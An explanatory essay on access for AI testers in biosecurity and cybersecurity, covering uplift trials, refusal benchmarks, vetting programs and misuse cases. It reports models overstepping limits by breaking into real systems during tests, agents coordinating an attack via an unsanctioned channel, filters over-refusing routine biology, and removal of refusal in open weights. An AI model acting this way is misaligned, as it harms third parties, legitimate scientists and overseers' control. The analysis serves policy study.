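This history gives some support to both sides. Well-meaning scientists created a hazardous list before anyone had reviewed the plan, and Ekins now asks about the publication, "should it have even happened?" But vetting by an AI company would not have prevented the experiment, because the researchers owned their program and had built it on open-source software. Governments also learned about a risk that the people closest to the technology had overlooked. None of these accounts mentions anyone using the idea to make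 a weapon, though anyone who had would be unlikely to announce it.

### How much do models help with biological work?

The size of these dangers depends on how useful a model's help is. Researchers can't measure this by asking volunteers to build a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doing so might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could be enough to break them. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

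| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Laboratory work that models the production of a virus | Models and internet (77 people) versus internet only (76) | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the three central tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them with technical backgrounds | Eight sets of problems on a computer | Models versus internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
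| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | A plan for reconstructing a virus | Beam versus Kimi K3 | Lower scores with Beam, but not statistically significant |

The laboratory trial is the largest of its kind. The research group Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no protocols or teacher, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals by those filters can't explain the weak result.

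Only nine people finished the central tasks, four with models and five without. The people with models got further on average. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. Pooling all the tasks, Active Site estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit or with models well over doubling the chance of success. The trial was too small for such difficult tasks, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

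One possible explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), found another when they examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. Active Site had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method, and counting only those people raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.

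Mistaken advice from the models may have caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but only a new trial could show how much more.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They say a beginner can learn these in weeks or months, while expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the participants without AI models grew cells. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three central tasks in eight weeks, so someone who learns one skill quickly may not learn enough of the others.

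The benefit is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their eight problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. The overall figure of 4.16 has a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, which is wide but well above no effect. One weakness is that much of the data comes from just ten people without technical backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without models. A few participants also found questions from two public tests online.

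*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. It also reports that AI agents have beaten the typical human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. A trial that recruits only novices could miss much of the danger.

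### Was the information already public?

Sceptics reply that an attacker could already find most of this information in journals or online. There is some support for this view. RAND ran a study with participants and concluded in 2024 that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. If models add little to what is public, leaked test results presumably do not add much either.

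The Meselson Center's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a case that supports both sides of the debate over openness. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical publications, and his organization set up a basic laboratory with guidance from the open literature. Published science helped people who wanted to commit mass murder, but the planned attack never happened, so having the papers was not enough.

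The newer trials test the sceptics' claim fairly directly, because their comparison groups could use the internet. If public information were enough, adding a model would have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models made a large difference to work on a computer, so the claim no longer looks convincing there. It is still defensible for laboratory work, though the main evidence for it comes from models that are now more than a year old. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report about AI and biological weapons, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known weapon is more alarming, though outsiders can't fully check it.

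Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of a biological weapon or will do so within two or three years. Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models for work that could support such weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of Active Site's trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They linked that result to a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

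These trials measured how much models help people, not what an attacker would gain from a leaked transcript, an answer key or a published test result. Someone who can already question a capable model probably gains little from reading another person's conversation with it. An answer key is more worrying, because if bad advice held back the novices in Active Site's trial, answers that experts had already checked might have helped them a good deal. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for a fairly small part of what testing produces, mainly expert-written material and methods for drawing out more of a model's capabilities.

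### Accidents during tests

Testing can also cause harm by accident. In a trial run by Active Site, beginners worked in a biosafety laboratory with safety training but no instructions for the equipment. That was reasonable because they were working on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A trial that used a dangerous virus could infect the participants and the people they met afterwards.

Cybersecurity tests led to several real break-ins in 2026. In these tests, an evaluator might give a model an imitation network and ask it to find a way in. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems outside the company. Their instructions described a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers get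 code for their own projects.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic partly blamed the behavior of the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

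Companies or their contractors ran these tests, not independent researchers. The people responsible already had approval, so checking their identities and motives would not have prevented the break-ins. Separating the tests from the internet more reliably might have prevented them. Independent researchers could make the same mistake, perhaps with fewer colleagues to notice it, and they would need the same precautions.

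## What is lost when only approved testers may look?

A company that approves twenty testers has just twenty people to worry about, but it can draw only on their languages, professions and suspicions. The terms of service already discourage many others from testing on their own. Approved testers also come to depend on the company, and other people struggle to check what they report.

### Problems that an approved tester would not look for

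Many harms are visible only to the people they affect. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice about chest pain in English but tells people who ask in Hausa to wait until morning. A panel of English-speaking virologists could study the model for a year without discovering this. A nurse in northern Nigeria might notice it within a week but is unlikely to be on any company's list of approved testers.

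It is easier to argue that limiting access to approved testers does harm than to measure that harm. The best testimony is from Longpre (2024), who said in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that companies' selective access programs skewed who took part. Some researchers also worried that an unwelcome finding would hurt their chances of a job at the company. A safe harbor wouldn't remove that worry, because no company can promise to hire its critics.

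Approved testers usually receive a question to study along with their access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and focused on the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Work on that risk, though worthwhile, would not uncover the bad advice in Hausa. No one drawing up a list of approved tests would have thought to include the name Greg Baker, which turned out to explain an apparent bias in the study of pain management. Dangerous abilities can also go unnoticed because no one thinks to look for them. The chemists who made a drug-discovery program propose nerve agents had never considered the possibility until a conference invited them to.

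Requiring approval also makes results harder to replicate. Anyone can recheck the pain study, but someone who tests a helpful-only model for biological risks usually has to keep the transcripts private, and few other people can get access to the same model to repeat the test. Even those who can may find that the model has changed, because companies keep updating models and their safeguards after release, as Longpre pointed out. A second approved team could repeat the most important tests, but the company would have to agree to that too.

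### Scientists who ask about toxins

Companies restrict ordinary users as well as testers. They train models to refuse dangerous biology requests and add filters that block such requests before or after the model runs. Scientists without special access run into these safeguards during legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often this happens.

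Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, adapting 61 routine tasks from published life-science research and inventing 46 red-team tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. One routine task asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One red-team task asks for help producing a protein without naming it or using the word "toxin", and the agent has to examine an attached file to discover that the protein is toxic.

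Wintermute and colleagues tried every task three times in 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it use files and tools. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, some of which now have successors. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

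Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react mainly to wording, not to the underlying biology. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. This helped slightly with the hidden hazards, as GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger may make it more likely to refuse everyone. The researchers call the improvement preliminary because the filters left the models so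 few cases to decide.

The strictest configuration would refuse about three in four requests like these from a scientist without special access. An agent may need many steps to finish a piece of research, and a refusal at any step can end the task. The scientist can reword the request, apply for vetted access or try another company, and the wide range of refusal rates suggests that changing companies would often work. Vetting is presumably easier for scientists at a large institute than for those at a small laboratory that has never dealt with an AI company.

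The specialists chose routine tasks that often contain alarming vocabulary, so these figures do not mean that companies refuse three-quarters of all biology questions. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the tasks. In the red-team tests, an agent counted as accepting a task if it tried to answer, so those results don't show how often the answers would have worked. Half of the paper's 16 authors work at American Wetware or LatchBio, and the tests ran on LatchBio's platform, so the team may have an interest in models that refuse less. Outsiders can't easily check for any resulting bias, because Wintermute and colleagues released only the two example tasks and restricted access to the rest for biosecurity reasons.

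*RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models from three jurisdictions, using matched sets of three prompts that keep the task the same but change the biological target and its risk classification. If a model helps with a human protein but refuses the same request about a pathogen protein, the target probably explains the difference. The paper treats it as an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly obstruct legitimate research. It adds that companies advertise lower rates of mistaken refusal without any shared evidence about scientific work.

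A company's own safety figures can hide the harm to legitimate research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a high refusal rate on SecureBio's BioTIER test does not show what is lost when a model refuses legitimate biology requests. The test penalizes refusals of harmless prompts, but on prompts that a model should answer only for verified researchers, it counts refusing a genuine but unverified scientist as correct.

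Refusals also deprive testers of information. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents three tasks related to laboratory work, including one on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. That task's prompt hid its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 detected it and refused every time. The refusals reflect well on the models' safeguards, but testers without a helpful-only model have to rely on those who have one to learn whether the models could have done the task.

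### Guests of the company

External evaluators can get past these refusals because a company lets them, and they need its goodwill to be invited back. The terms vary. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote private reports for the four companies, which could then decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public version. A company with that power can withhold the evidence that would persuade a sceptic of an unwelcome conclusion.

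The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test of independence, because the evaluators were examining a company's failure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported how the agents had coordinated the attack through an unsanctioned message board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

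That assurance has some value because all three had reputations to protect, but OpenAI limited what they could investigate. They examined one week in July and answered a fixed list of questions, which did not include whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. They could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

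### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on the employees who answer their questions. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation. OpenAI dismissed him on October 1, 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the company's response to the incident, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face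 incident.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes further details reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI suspected the three of telling Greenblatt about its model designs, partly through disappearing messages on Signal. Its inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats.

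The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they deny being the source for the article about Astra. In a joint letter of October 8, they said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Korbak said OpenAI had objected, verbally but not in writing, to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." According to Wang, OpenAI objected to Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and then failed to remove when asked. Balesni said the researchers were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

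Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell an outsider something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Disappearing messages might be a sign of concealment or just a privacy setting, and they leave little evidence of which. The case is also confusing because OpenAI had let Greenblatt into its offices to investigate the attack, and within weeks suspected its own staff of revealing too much to Greenblatt. The published accounts do not establish what the messages said or whether they concerned the investigation.

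The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were its own employees, so it did not punish an external evaluator. The dismissals can't have influenced the findings in METR's report, which came out on August 26, more than a month earlier. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not exclude outsiders altogether, since in November it named four organizations whose staff would become embedded assessors.

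The episode shows that an evaluator's independence can depend on people the evaluator doesn't employ. OpenAI could remove METR's main technical contact without publicly explaining why. Other employees may now say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI was right about all three. The safe harbors that outside researchers want would not help, because they don't cover staff.

Evaluators may need staff to tell them about problems a company would rather keep quiet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes an October 29 letter to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including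 staff who talked to safety groups.

### Ten testers or a thousand?

An invented example compares the benefits of more testers with the risks. Suppose a model has a flaw, and each tester has a 5% chance of finding it and a 0.1% chance of leaking something dangerous. If the testers are independent, meaning that one person's success or carelessness does not affect another's, the chance that at least one of *n* testers finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The third column shows what happens if the testers share a blind spot, which is explained below.

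| Testers | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of finding it with a shared blind spot | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 63% |

Increasing the number of independent testers from ten to a hundred adds 59 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and about 8.5 points to the chance of a leak. That is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than seven times as much harm as missing the flaw. Going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than one point to the chance of finding the flaw but 54 points to the chance of a leak. The extra 900 testers are worth having only if a leak would do less than about a ninetieth as much harm as missing the flaw.

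A leak from a bias audit easily meets that condition, since the auditor probably wants to publish the answers anyway. A leak about a pathogen could be worse than leaving the flaw undiscovered, because it might give an attacker something they would never have found alone. Even then, the example isn't an argument for the smallest possible group, since ten testers would miss the flaw 60% of the time.

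The assumption of independence is more realistic for common flaws. A real model has many of them, and people who speak different languages and do different jobs will try different things, so the thousandth tester may still notice something new. Far fewer people know enough to test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Many of them will have similar training and have read the same papers, so they may overlook the same thing.

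Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot all the testers share, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of finding it. The average tester's chance is still 5%, but the group's chance never rises above 50%, however many similar people join. Going from ten testers to a hundred is now worthwhile only if a leak would do less than about twice the harm of missing the flaw. The next 900 testers add almost nothing except the risk of leaks. For catastrophic flaws, a company would do better to look for a few people with different expertise than to recruit more people like those it already has.

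Leaks may not be independent either. If every tester has to work on one secure system, and nothing can leak unless that system is breached, the risk could stay at 0.1% even with a thousand testers, but a single breach could expose everyone's work. In practice, people can remember what they saw or photograph a screen, so extra testers would still add some risk. A larger group might also be less careful. If each tester's chance of leaking rose to 1%, a hundred testers would be about as likely to cause a leak as the thousand in the table.

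### Models that anyone can download

Limits on testers work only while someone controls access to the model. An open-weight model running on someone's own machine doesn't have the company filters that produced most of the refusals in the study by Wintermute and colleagues. The model may still refuse because of its training, but users can undo that too. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that refusal in open-weight language models depends on a single direction in their internal activity, and that removing it breaks the safety training in several families of models.

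With open-weight models, independent researchers avoid several of the problems with approval. They can make their own helpful-only version, choose their own questions and name the exact copy they used so that others can repeat the test. A scientist whose antivenom project keeps triggering a company's filter can also switch to an open-weight model. Strict filters on closed models may therefore push some legitimate biology towards models that have weaker safeguards and that no company can monitor for misuse.

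People who favor restriction reply that the most capable models are still closed and kept on companies' own servers, so the most worrying abilities are likely to appear there first. If an open-weight model took six months to catch up with a closed one, restricting the closed model would keep its abilities from most attackers for about that long. Governments and DNA suppliers could use that time to prepare, especially if approved testers had warned them what to expect.

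I think this reply is right about the newest abilities, but it doesn't help with the ones open-weight models already have. In 2025, for example, the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss already seemed able to gather information about biological threats, and a stronger closed model doesn't change that. An attacker needs a model that is good enough for the task, which may not be the best one available.

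The case for allowing only approved testers is strongest before a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer still controls every copy and can delay the release if a test finds a dangerous capability. After the release, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A rule about who may test those copies would mainly restrict researchers willing to obey it.

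## How can a trustworthy tester be recognized?

As long as a developer controls every copy of a model, it can check people before they test it. Nobody can check intentions directly, so developers look at evidence such as a person's employer, research plan or professional reputation. Most experience with these checks comes from programs for people who want to use a powerful model for defense, because AI companies have built far fewer programs for people who want to test one.

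### Five kinds of check

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose checking who uses biological AI tools, much as banks have to check who their customers are. They argue that filters on requests and outputs are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. A filter can recognize a known toxin but may miss a new one, which is a reason to check the person as well as the request.

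| Method | Who decides | What they check | After a refusal | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and employer | Usually the company | ID, work email, business registration | Usually a new application | People with no institution, or an obscure one |
| Research plan | The company or a funder | Purpose, methods, precautions | Usually a revised plan | People who explore without a fixed plan |
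| Neutral gatekeeper | A university, funder or nonprofit | Affiliation and support for the project | An appeal, if the body offers one | People outside its network |
| Recognized group | The group or an accrediting body | Qualifications and past work | An appeal, if the group offers one | Newcomers and the group's critics |
| Good faith afterwards | A reviewer or a court | What the tester actually did | The tester defends their conduct | Nobody at first, but people who can't afford a dispute may stay away |

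An identity check is quick and makes it harder to apply under a fake identity, but it reveals very little about what the applicant intends to do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, sets out how security professionals can use Claude with fewer restrictions. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days.

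A research plan reveals more, and a reviewer can later compare it with what the person asked the model. But if the reviewer works for the company, the company learns in advance what the test will look for, and could refuse an awkward question or fix that one weakness before the test begins.

A neutral gatekeeper has less reason to do either. Companies that make synthetic DNA already rely on something similar. NTI reports that when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the companies often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. A university could vouch for AI testers in the same way, but a journalist or a self-employed researcher has no such officer to vouch for them.

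Cybersecurity also has professional bodies whose judgement a company can rely on. A firm that wants to use Claude for authorized break-ins can support its application to Anthropic with full membership of FIRST, an association of security teams, or with a testing accreditation such as CREST. A small firm with neither can offer other evidence, including a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognized certificates. People who test models for dangerous biology have no credential as well established as these, although European Union rules set some qualifications for evaluators. Companies could accept membership of the AI Evaluator Forum as a credential, but its existing members would then influence which of their rivals got access.

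Under the safe harbor proposed in 2024, people would be judged mainly by their conduct. This would let in unknown researchers, whom every other method tends to exclude, but action would come only after any damage had been done. Judging conduct also requires records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that users of Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor safety. An evaluator with secret test questions would therefore be giving them to the company whose model they are testing.

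### Stricter checks for riskier tools

NTI's proposal for biology software combines several of these methods. The checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user runs it through the developer's servers or downloads all of it.

| Risk of the tool | Example | Checks to use it online | Checks to download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
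| Low | A general model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | None | Identity and affiliation |
| Medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Identity and affiliation | The same, plus a reason for access |
| High | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identity, affiliation and a reason for access | The same, plus a specific project that needs the tool |

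Online users face lighter checks because the host can watch for odd patterns and cut off their access. A work email address might be enough for them. Someone who must give a reason for access might have a video call with the gatekeeper and show publications or conference talks. Someone who must have a specific project might supply grant documents, and the gatekeeper might call a colleague to confirm that the project exists.

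NTI acknowledges that such measures often favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. It therefore lets applicants offer a reasonable explanation in place of the usual evidence. One expert it interviewed wanted a person, not an automated check, to make the decision. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or facing intimidation over their research interests. NTI recommends transparent and consistent criteria, but its recommendations do not include an appeals process.

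The proposal is mainly about users, but one passage would also help testers. NTI wants gatekeepers to treat peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A scientist who doubted a developer's published results could therefore ask for the tool to check them. The AI companies' own programs offer such a scientist much less.

### Permission to use a model, or to attack it

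Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

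Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In June the company added about 150. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people an attack could affect is a sensible basis for deciding who most needs help, but it doesn't measure trustworthiness, and using it to grant access would exclude almost any small research group.

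In October Anthropic expanded its more formal Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organizations that break into systems with the owner's permission, and it allows each one up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for work on systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Glasswing members move to this top level without a new review for the models they already use.

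Anthropic said in an earlier version of its guide that it might refuse an organization because it could not confirm what the organization does, or because it worried that a government could compel the organization to share its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic does not offer outside review. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

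Approval covers security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent bug-bounty research. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. A bank could therefore use Claude to attack its own network, but its approval would not let it test whether Claude will help someone make a toxin.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense works on the same principle, giving approved groups free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for hazards, among the first participants. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tells applicants to explain who is involved, what they will do and how they will share the results. The application form also has sections on biosecurity and access controls. OpenAI does not give detailed reasons for refusals, but it accepts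 revised proposals.

These reviews assess the project as well as the person, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. But the approved projects are for work such as vaccines and early-warning systems, so a group that wanted to show that GPT-Rosalind was unsafe would need a different arrangement. OpenAI says it will continue to support independent evaluations by "trusted biosecurity organizations and government AI institutes", which leaves out independent researchers without the backing of such an organization.

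OpenAI invites some individuals to attack its biological safeguards. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. The version for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 had five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private program and raised the reward to $50,000.

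Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI also invites people from a list of red teamers it has already vetted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so those accepted may test the model but not criticize it. Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense, but it is harder to defend hiding the fact that someone found one. When OpenAI announced a higher reward in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier one.

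### Five cases of scientists using Claude

All these programs assume that a gatekeeper can distinguish a legitimate biologist from a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence of how hard that is, describing five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

In the first, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later used other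 companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

The second case involved a researcher at a credible institution who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plans included introducing mutations linked to airborne spread. Because Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help.

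In the third case, someone used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The filters let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

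The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. The collection also included starting points for paralyzing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filters mostly did not interfere, because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

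### What the cases imply about credentials

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Some coverage was less careful. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the evidence. Volz wrote of "potential plots" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

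Much of the suspicious behavior has an innocent explanation. Anthropic does not serve the countries where these scientists worked, so anyone there who wants to use Claude has to hide their location, even to study painkillers. The company banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, not for the biology research. The vague progress reports are more troubling, but the researcher might have kept them vague to protect unpublished work. Anthropic withheld the names, countries and some technical details, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't test either explanation. It also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such research is.

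If the scientists were dangerous, their credentials would not have revealed it. They had scientific skills, and several had the backing of institutions or state programs, so they might have passed many of the checks that NTI proposes. In the chikungunya case, the affiliation was itself a reason for suspicion. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher could answer all of a gatekeeper's questions honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

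Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programs are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities", because a filter can't reliably detect a user's intentions. A credential check can't either. It might well have kept these five groups out, but mainly because of where they worked, and excluding people by workplace would also keep out many who are harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

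Reviewing projects would have worked better in some of the cases. The chikungunya application described the worrying experiments, so a biologist would not have needed to guess at anyone's motives. The orthopoxvirus and venom projects would have been harder to judge because their stated aims were good. Stronger identity checks might also have slowed the banned operator, who returned under new names, but an approved user can still share an account.

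None of the five groups was testing Claude, and testers are probably easier to supervise. A scientist may need a model's help for years and in unpredictable directions, but someone running a dangerous-capability evaluation can often agree on a set of questions and an end date, and a reviewer can notice if they ask about something else. These limits don't require anyone to know what the tester is thinking, though they would suit an evaluation of known risks better than an open-ended search for new ones.

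### Who should hold the gate?

The argument for letting the company decide is that it can see what people do with its model and stop them quickly. Anthropic found the five cases through its own monitoring, and no university would have had the data. But a company that chooses its testers can also keep out its critics, and applicants refused by the current programs have nobody else to complain to.

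Anthropic has suggested that an independent body "might be the ideal home" for the work of Project Glasswing, though it was discussing the defense of software, not tests of Claude. Such bodies are beginning to appear in biology. CEPI, which supports the development of vaccines against epidemics, plans to define objective criteria in advance for every level of access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system that draws on biological data. CEPI's main difficulty is ensuring that responsible scientists anywhere in the world can get access, which it discussed at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. The experts NTI interviewed also expected platforms of this kind to be expensive to set up and maintain.

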